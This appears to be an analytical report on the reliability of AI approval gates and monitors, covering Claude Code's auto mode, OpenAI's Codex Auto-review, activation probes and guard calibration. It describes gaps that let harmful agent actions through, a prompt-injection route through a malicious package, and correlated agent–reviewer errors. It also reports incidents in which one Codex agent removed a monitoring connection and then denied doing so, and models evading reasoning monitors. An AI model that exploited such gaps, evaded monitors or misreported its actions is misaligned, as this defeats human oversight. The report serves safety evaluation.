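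The result applies to people who approve one request after another. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the gate's performance stayed flat. A person who sees only a few important actions a week might do better, though even the testers who had seen few requests approved most of the dangerous commands. Outside the study, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Many of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people still read plans. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, a kind of review the study didn't test.

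People probably did worse in the test than they would on their own projects. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do harm. The commands were probably also relatively easy for the gate to judge, because they were clearly dangerous and the user had never asked for them. That left little doubt about consent, which the gate misjudged more often than anything else in March.

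Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it planted. If many testers saw the same ones, the 1,053 results aren't independent, and the 11% that the gate missed might all come from a few commands. An agent that used one of those commands would nearly always get through. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the gate or for the testers.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the gate is better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacked agents, which rested on 720 failed attacks by the testing company Trajectory Labs. As an example of an attack that might work, he described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data.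 The command to run it looks like routine preparation for a test.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

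This comparison can't show that the gate caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because mistakes there can do more damage. Such sessions would contain more serious harm even if the gate and the user were equally good at stopping it.

Because the comparison includes only flagged sessions, its rates also depend on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they also flag 357 harmless sessions with manual approval and 976 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. The systems could well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because those sessions are longer. To rule this out,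 Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions took place in each mode and how many it flagged.

The bias could also favour manual approval. Longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to do harm, so a per-session comparison may understate how much the gate helps.

The grading model had to decide whether the user had asked for an action, a judgment the gate itself tends to get wrong. If both models wrongly classify a vague remark as consent, the grader would count harm that the gate let through as requested and leave it out of the auto-mode figure. People could check for this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

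Still, the comparison used real sessions, unlike the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also found that the difference between the modes held at every level of severity it tested. And without the gate, many users wouldn't review actions carefully. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had set up at least one standing permission for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approval turned off.

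The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the gate works, but false alarms alone could explain it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 independent actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block. Someone would have to review a sample of Gusto's blocks to estimate how many were correct.

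### Which figures still describe the product

Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July and, from 14 August, the default for new sessions on several plans. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported in late September that it was the default from version 2.1.283. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans within a week, though its published figures cover only Claude Code. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs and a configuration for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

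These users get a different gate from the one Anthropic tested in March. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a gate that normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. The gate also reads the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a summary of what would be lost. It now checks edits to certain sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, but other edits in the project folder still skip it, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains.

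Anthropic has also changed what the gate should block, adding dozens of rules. The gate must now block data leaks even when the user requests them, and it checks whether a destination for code is public or private. The 5.7% miss rate for invented leaks is therefore probably out of date. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the gate, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

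Other rules became looser. In March the gate's default rules blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, and later versions generally allow it. Anthropic may have good reasons, since many developers work this way. But some actions that counted as harmful in March may now count as harmless, so anyone rerunning the old test would first need to check its labels. Otherwise a narrower definition of harm could look like an improvement in the gate, much as JPMorgan's new model made its risk look lower.

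Reaching the limit on repeated blocks also no longer ends an unattended run. The blocked action doesn't happen, but the agent keeps working and can try something else. At the March miss rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would get through 84% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a limit that ended the run would have cut such a series short.

The most recent independent test is from October. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2.1.288 on 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so the gate couldn't tell the two apart by reading the command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The gate blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless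 twins.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the gate with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the judging model what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and false alarms on the harmless twins fell to 2.0%. The agent and the judging model stayed the same, so the gate's main weakness in this test was a lack of information. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message sent over the internet, so the researchers cut off network access. They also designed the hidden-harm tasks themselves.

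On a broader set of 682 tasks designed by another group, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper, which again ran inside Claude Code. These are shares of all tasks, not miss rates, because in many tasks the agent never attempted the harmful action. Wu and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's comparable gate because, with its default settings, most of the harmful actions in their tasks would never reach it.

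However, Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's rules and procedure with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge instead of a Claude model. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash. A Claude model might judge ambiguous commands better or worse, but it would have the same difficulty judging a harmful tool whose contents it can't see.

| Test | Harmful cases | Result | Gate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
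| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed | Sonnet 4.6, original rules |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 invented leaks | 5.7% missed | Sonnet 4.6, original rules |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unauthorised actions | 81% missed | The April version |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | 11% missed | Exact version not given |
| Wu and colleagues, October | 102 tasks with hidden harm | 62.7% ended in harm | Version 2.1.288 with an OpenAI model |

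The August figure is the best available for obviously dangerous commands. For overeager actions, the 17% from March is still the only published rate on real cases, and it was measured with a model and rules that Anthropic has since replaced. The same is true of the 0.4% false-alarm rate. Anthropic's August article doesn't repeat either test, although the company said in March that it would keep expanding its collection of overeager actions.

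Even new figures from Anthropic might not fit a particular customer. Users can describe which servers and storage they trust, add exceptions and rewrite most of the gate's rules. A developer's exception can override an ordinary block rule set by their company, but not a rule in the strictest category. Commands covered by narrow standing permissions still skip the gate unless the customer turns on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands through it. Anthropic can also change the gate's model remotely. Two companies using the same version of Claude Code may therefore have different miss rates, so a company that measures its own needs to record its settings and the gate's model along with the version number.

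## OpenAI's Auto-review: testing a gate with synthetic cases and past approvals

A month after Anthropic released auto mode, OpenAI added a similar gate, Auto-review, to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that the gate approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It denied between 90% and 99% of the dangerous actions in OpenAI's tests, depending on which actions OpenAI counted. OpenAI treated users' past approvals as correct when calculating the first figure and based the second mostly on invented cases, so neither directly measures how often the gate is wrong about real actions.

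### What reaches the gate

Codex normally works in a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It has to ask permission to do anything else, such as download a package. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides on these requests instead of the user, and the sandbox stays the same.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent receives the proposed action and a shortened record of the session, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Because it reads results, it can check who owns a computing job, which Claude Code's gate can't, but it also reads any instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

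The illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Trębacz and colleagues also shows what became of the 720 that reached the gate:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. But the gate does not review the other 9,280 actions. The sandbox stops them from sending data out, but the agent could still delete unsaved work in the project folder or write insecure code that somebody later runs. The illustration also omits commands that a user has exempted, which run outside the sandbox without review.

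After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the agent's alternative stays inside the sandbox, the gate doesn't check whether it is safer.

Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make its requests look harmless. They want other monitors for that, including ones that read the model's reasoning. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. OpenAI has since found that its Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning when testers told them to.

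### The April results

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| All actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% went ahead |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% denied |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% of sessions had a denial |

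Most of the 99.93% are actions the gate didn't review. If the gate in the illustration had denied 72 of its 720 requests, about ten times as many as it did, 99.28% of all actions would still have gone ahead.

The MonitoringBench figure can include false alarms, because a session counts as caught if the gate would deny any action in it, and even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long session. The denial might also come after the damage.

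The overeager cases cover unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues don't report the number of cases. With 100 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval around 90.3% would run from about 83% to 95%, and with 1,000, from about 88% to 92%. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's gate is better than Anthropic's, which missed 17% of real overeager actions, because the two gates were tested on different cases.

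A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The 99.3% covers attempts to run remote code, steal secrets and upload data to outsiders. Across all of OpenAI's categories, which also include destructive deletions and data tampering, the gate denies 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain in a footnote that the gate allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

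This explanation is plausible because OpenAI wants the gate to block destructive actions that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage, so the gate would usually be right to let an agent delete a temporary file. But OpenAI also wants the gate to stop an agent that follows an outsider's instructions when they conflict with the user's. An agent that deletes a temporary file for an attacker may do something worse on the attacker's next instruction.

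The two percentages don't show how badly the gate did in the added categories, because OpenAI hasn't published how many cases each category contains. If these categories make up a share w of all cases, the gate's catch rate r in them satisfies 0.993(1 − w) + wr = 0.902.

| Share of cases in the added categories | Catch rate in those categories |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 81% |

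Severity labels can also change the result. Suppose the gate denies 902 of 1,000 test attacks and allows 98. Researchers review the 98 and decide that 60 were too minor to count, which raises the catch rate to 902 of 940, or 96%. But some of the denied attacks may have been just as minor. If 300 were, excluding them too would lower the rate to 602 of 640, or 94%, and those 300 denials would arguably be false alarms.

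If researchers re-examine only the gate's misses, its score can rise but not fall. OpenAI could avoid this by having people label the severity of each case before the gate sees it, and by publishing a result for each category.

### Past approvals as a yardstick

To measure usability, OpenAI took requests that its staff had approved in March 2026 and counted how many the gate would also approve. This measure counts a denial as a mistake even if the command was harmful and the user should not have approved it. OpenAI built the gate partly because tired or inexpert users approve commands they don't understand. In Anthropic's later study, paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

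Consider two gates that review 10,000 approved requests, of which 50 are harmful:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests denied | 50 | 90 |
| Harmful requests denied | 40 | 0 |
| Harmful requests approved | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement with users | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Gate A is better in every way, but both get the same score. A gate that approved everything would score 100%.

OpenAI reasonably uses the figure as evidence of usability. Even if every denial was wrong, the gate would have stopped only about 0.9% of the requests that users wanted. But using the figure to choose between versions of the gate is dangerous, because a version that repeats more of the users' mistaken approvals will score higher.

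The sample also leaves out requests that users refused, which could have shown whether the gate recognises the dangers people do notice. It can't include users who had switched to unrestricted mode, because they had no requests to approve.

A better measure wouldn't take much more work. At this rate the gate denies only about 90 of every 10,000 approved requests, so independent reviewers could label all the denials and a random sample of the approvals.

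In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test that doesn't depend on what users clicked. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation in four contexts, two authorised and two unauthorised. A refund, for example, might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 contexts without seeing each other's labels or the models' answers. All three agreed on 186, and discussion of the other 14 changed three of the majority labels.

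A gate that approves everything gets half of these contexts wrong. Qwen3Guard, one of the models tested, approved all 80 authorised requests in the test set, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A test that used only authorised requests would have given it a perfect score. Qwen3Guard's designers built it to detect unsafe content, not to check permissions, so the poor result isn't surprising.

Jing and colleagues also found that a gate can block an action without having judged it. In one run, a small model blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks happened because software couldn't read the model's answer. It also blocked 70 of the 80 authorised requests, partly for the same reason. Auto-review also blocks an action when a review fails, according to a developer's note quoted in Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many of the denials in their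 tests, if any, came from failed reviews.

### Synthetic dangerous cases

OpenAI invents dangerous cases because its traffic contains too few. In the illustration, the gate denied seven of 720 requests. If all seven were harmful and the gate catches 90% of harmful requests, about eight of the 720 were harmful. But the 90% figure comes from synthetic tests. If the gate catches only half of real harmful requests, 14 could have been harmful.

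Invented cases may be easier for a gate to judge than real ones. People who write dangerous commands for a test tend to make the danger obvious, such as by having the command send a password to an unknown website. In a real session, the command may look routine, and the danger may depend on a remark the user made an hour earlier. Claude Code's gate missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in one test and 81% of unauthorised actions in another, where the commands were ordinary and the user's permission was unclear.

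So OpenAI needs evidence that its cases resemble real ones. It could take a real session and change a single detail, such as who owns the files that the agent deletes. Trębacz and colleagues call their datasets "synthetically augmented", which suggests they did something similar, but they don't describe the procedure. OpenAI could also mix real and invented sessions and ask people to pick out the invented ones. If that's easy, the gate may be responding to the same clues that people use.

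Replaying real incidents is more realistic. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI tested another set of safeguards, including a monitor that can pause a session, by recreating a small number of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught far more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI again considered the misses low-severity. However, developers can replay only incidents that somebody noticed, and safeguards designed in response to an incident should do well when it happens again.

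Two incidents in October show how hard it is to anticipate real failures. On 3 October, a Codex agent told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, applied that instruction to automated security alerts and removed their intended recipients. Three days later, another agent removed a connection to a monitoring system while adapting code, then denied doing so. Nothing stopped either run automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

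Both actions weakened security, a type of harm included in OpenAI's April test. OpenAI requires Auto-review for internal use of Codex, but EconoTimes doesn't say whether the gate allowed these actions or never received them. The second agent was editing code, which it could probably do inside the sandbox. If so, the gate wouldn't have reviewed the edit, and even one that scored 100% on the synthetic cases wouldn't have stopped it.

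### When the agent and the gate make the same mistake

In April, the gate and the monitor that reviewed sessions afterwards both ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the developer's note that Navigara quotes, an early version of the gate fell back on the agent's own model if GPT-5.4 wasn't available, so one copy of a model was judging another copy's requests.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the separate role still matters. An agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the sandbox as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. This helps when the agent is too eager, but not when both models misinterpret the user's request. If both interpret "clean up old branches" to include the shared ones, the agent will ask to delete them and the reviewer will approve.

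Synthetic tests can miss this problem because the cases don't come from the agent's own misunderstandings. Suppose the gate shares the misunderstandings behind half of an agent's harmful requests and approves all of those requests. If it catches 90% of the rest, it catches 45% overall, but it may still score 90% on the synthetic tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Leaving out correct answers keeps two models from seeming similar just because both are usually right. These matches were substantially more common among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also among more accurate models. A company that upgrades its gate to a more accurate model may therefore get fewer errors, but the agent may share a larger proportion of those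 that remain.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of ten language models that judge the output of AI systems. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the usual formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

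For a gate, what matters most is how often two monitors miss the same harmful action. If each misses a share m and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 10%:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.21, a second monitor stops about 70% of what the first one misses, but nearly three times as many harmful actions get past both as would if the monitors were independent. The 0.21 is only a guide, because Hossain and colleagues didn't measure it on gates. A company would need to measure the correlation on its own examples of harmful actions.

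Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, and found that errors were correlated between the two kinds too. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers couldn't separate the possible causes, which include shared habits from training and disagreement among the human raters. When a human label is wrong, two judges that are both right will seem to have made the same mistake.

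*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) adds that when a company combines several monitors, their skill matters more than their model family. Good monitors agree with each other more than weak ones, which often disagree because they make different mistakes. A company that picks a weak monitor just because it is different may gain little. The study didn't test long agent sessions, where the result might differ.

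Changing the evidence a monitor sees may work better than changing the model. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models judging, from the same email, whether an agent may pay a supplier's invoice. A convincing forgery could fool all three, but a weaker check that compared the bank details with the company's own records might catch it. In Wu and colleagues' test of Claude Code's rules, showing the same judging model what a command would change prevented most of the harm.

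A second check also adds false alarms. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, which supplied the correct answers. One model wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring a second model to approve as well stopped that request but blocked 171 more of the 767 authorised ones.

### Which model does the reviewing now

It isn't publicly clear whether GPT-5.4 still does the reviewing. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 16 April, two weeks before OpenAI published its results, a change to Codex's code replaced the name "gpt-5.4" in the gate with "codex-auto-review". OpenAI can change the model behind that label without changing the name customers see.

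In July, sayan-oai's *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* updated the gate's settings along with those of the newer GPT-5.6, but its description doesn't identify the reviewing model. Codex still used the label in August, according to Vaughan. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked which model was behind the label, and the only reply repeated the label.

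The agent has changed, since Codex now offers OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*. After the October incidents, OpenAI also revised the gate to block attempts to disable monitoring. EconoTimes reports no error rate for the revised gate, and OpenAI's documentation still refers readers to the April post for test results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include newer tests, in a section called "Respecting Auto-Review", of whether an agent tries to get around the gate. These tests don't measure how many harmful actions the gate catches, which matters because an agent that never tries to evade the gate can still misunderstand a user and ask permission to delete the wrong files.

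A newer reviewing model may well do better than the one OpenAI tested. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at understanding what users wanted. But a customer who wants to retest the gate whenever its model changes can't tell from the label when it has changed.

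## Activation probes: why a good ranking score does not make a usable alarm

The gates in Claude Code and Codex are language models, so each check means paying for a second model to read the agent's action. An activation probe is a much cheaper monitor because it reuses numbers that the agent's model has already computed. Researchers usually judge a probe by how well it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, but an operator needs an alarm that goes off at a particular score. One probe that Gao tested had a high ranking score, 0.92 out of 1, but it caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

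### How a probe works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations at one layer and train a small classifier to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

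Gao found that recording the activations of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no measurable delay for a single request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as language models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in the public versions of Gemini to check users' requests rather than an agent's actions.

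A model computes its activations from its input text, so, as Gao points out, an ideal reader of the same text could do at least as well as a probe. Probes are useful because ideal readers don't exist and good ones are expensive.

### What AUROC measures

The usual ranking score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

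Suppose two monitors each score 10 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, which makes 1,000 possible pairs:

- **Monitor A** ranks nine harmful actions above everything else and the tenth at the very bottom.
- **Monitor B** ranks ten harmless actions at the top, then all ten harmful ones, then the other 90 harmless ones.

Monitors A and B both rank 900 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.9. If the operator can tolerate five false alarms, monitor A catches nine harmful actions, but monitor B catches none because its ten highest scores all belong to harmless actions.

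AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use because they would stop too much harmless work. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show where to set the threshold. Adding 10 to every score, for example, would leave AUROC unchanged.

A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In one experiment, Gao trained a monitor to do well specifically at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81% of its targets instead of 78%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gao had already looked at the test results and because a version aimed at 5% false alarms caught fewer targets than before.

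### Many steps, many chances of a false alarm

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a single alarm can interrupt the whole task. If each harmless step has a chance p of setting off an alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, this grows quickly:

| Harmless steps in the task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
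|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Real steps are rarely independent, so the true rate for ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and more data on single steps won't narrow that range.

If steps were independent, an operator who wanted false alarms on only 5% of harmless ten-step tasks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. A simpler method is to take the highest score from each harmless task and set the threshold so that 5% of those scores exceed it. The operator then measures the rate per task directly and doesn't need to know how the steps depend on each other.

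### Setting a threshold from harmless cases

Suppose an operator wants false alarms on at most 5% of harmless tasks. It collects m harmless tasks that weren't used to train the probe and records the probe's highest score on each. It then sets the alarm threshold at the largest of these m scores, so only a higher score raises an alarm.

This threshold gives a true false-alarm rate above 5% only if all m tasks scored below the top 5% of harmless scores. The chance of that is 0.95^m, as in the calculation for a gate that passes every test, so 59 tasks give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. For a 10% limit, 29 tasks are enough.

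With more tasks, the operator can choose a lower threshold, which catches more harm. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, it is too low only when fewer than r of the m tasks fall in the top 5%. For 100 tasks, the chance that the threshold is too low is 3.7% with the second-highest score and 11.8% with the third-highest, so the operator can go no lower than the second-highest. The fifth-highest score, which would flag 5% of the sample, would be too low 44% of the time.

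The guarantee covers false alarms only. A threshold can satisfy it and catch nothing. It also assumes that:

- the harmless tasks are independent of each other;
- future tasks come from the same mix as the ones in the sample;
- the operator sets the threshold once, and doesn't try several samples and keep the result it likes best.

Even then, the rate is an average over all tasks. One team's tasks could set off far more alarms than another's.

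Labelling mistakes can also raise the threshold. A harmful task mislabelled as harmless will tend to score high, and two such tasks among 100 could be enough to set the threshold. The false-alarm rate would still be within the limit, but the monitor would miss more harmful tasks.

### Gao's tests in four settings

Gao set thresholds in this way for monitors in four settings. The table gives results for the monitors that combined a probe with information from the text. "Calibration cases" are the independent cases without the target event that Gao used to set the threshold.

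| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | False alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
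| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

Probes helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding activations raised the catch rate from 38% to 64% in Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% in LASR. The LASR result is more convincing because its text-only monitor included forecasts from a larger language model, while the one in Models Under Pressure used only the words. Some LASR test requests had appeared in the training data, but the improvement remained when Gao removed them. At the 10% limit the gains were smaller, and the one in Models Under Pressure could have been due to chance.

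AgentDojo is the test closest to what a gate does. An agent uses a tool that returns a result containing an attacker's instructions. The monitor reads the agent's activations at the next step and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attack. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts.

The probe with the AUROC of 0.92 averaged the activations over the whole request. At the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% limit it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either limit. The zero is probably not just bad luck, since a probe that really caught more than about 8% of such cases would probably have caught at least one. But the AUROC was calculated by comparing single attempts, while the threshold has to stay above the highest score from several safe attempts. That difference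 explains some of the gap between the high AUROC and the few cases caught.

Two other AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms. At the 10% limit, a probe that read only the last token raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same mix, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred about once in 600 tries. Gao had used different user tasks for the two sets, and evidently they differed in a way that raised the false-alarm rate. The text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, so this weakness isn't limited to probes.

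The text-only monitor's false-alarm rate also varied by tool. At the 5% limit, it was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks that used Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-records software through a browser. The test covered 2,237 browser steps, but steps from the same task template aren't independent, so the calibration sample has to be counted in templates. Only 23 were available, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported no catch rate. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, which could have been misreported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

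Gao doesn't conclude that probes fail in general, and the four settings can't show how often they fail in practice because they aren't a random sample. Gao analysed the two favourable settings after seeing earlier results on them, and AgentDojo had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Both agent tests used one fairly small model and read one of its layers. Nobody tried to evade the probes, and Gao didn't measure how much harm a needless review or block would do.

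### Short prompts in the test, long ones in use

Google DeepMind's probes give a more extreme example of a threshold that didn't carry over. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using short prompts, then tested the probes on new short prompts and on very long ones made up mostly of harmless computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | False alarms, short | Misses, short | False alarms, long | Misses, long |
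|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 1.1% | 14% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.3% | 10% | 0.0% | 88% |
| MultiMax, 20 parts, highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 10% | 82% | 0% |
| Rolling average, highest 10-token stretch | 0.7% | 9% | 1.2% | 3% |

All four probes look similar on short prompts. On long ones, the averaging probes miss a harmful request because the harmless code around it lowers the average score. The MultiMax probe relies on the highest-scoring tokens, and a long prompt has many more harmless tokens that could score high, much as a long task has more steps that could set off an alarm.

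The rolling-average probe mostly avoided both problems without training on long prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

Kramár and colleagues also tried combining a probe with a language model. They accepted the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests to the language model. With about 8% of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in these results is large. This seems a sensible way to use a monitor that needs little compute, but a harmful request that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches the language model.

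### Whether a stated 90% means 90%

Escalating uncertain cases works only if the monitor is less confident when it is wrong. An operator who sets a threshold by weighing the damage from each kind of error also needs the monitor's stated probabilities to be accurate.

A reliability diagram is a way to check them. The operator sorts cases into groups by stated probability of harm. For each group, it plots the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that turned out harmful on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Here is an example with 100 actions:

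| Actions in group | Average stated probability | Actually harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2 (4%) | 1 point |
| 30 | 60% | 9 (30%) | 30 points |
| 20 | 95% | 14 (70%) | 25 points |

The lower two rows would appear well below the diagonal because the monitor overstates the danger. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the groups, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 25 = 14.5 points, usually written 0.145. Real tests often use ten groups, as the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

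Most published measurements concern guard models, classifiers that judge whether a message or a chatbot's answer is unsafe. These studies usually compare a guard's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that guards tend to be overconfident. Two studies from September 2026, *Safety-Flag* (Hu) and *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues), cover newer guards and allow a comparison.

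| Guard | ECE, Hu | Miss rate, Hu | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 17% | – |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 11% | 0.109 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 35% | 0.095 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 50% | 0.119 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | – | 0.138 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | – | – | 0.088 |

WildGuard is better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 in Hu's tests but worse in the other study, which used a different mix of texts. Even within one study, Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.03 on one collection of texts and 0.27 on another. An ECE measured on someone else's data is therefore a poor guide to the ECE on a company's own data. LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, so other researchers need to confirm its lead.

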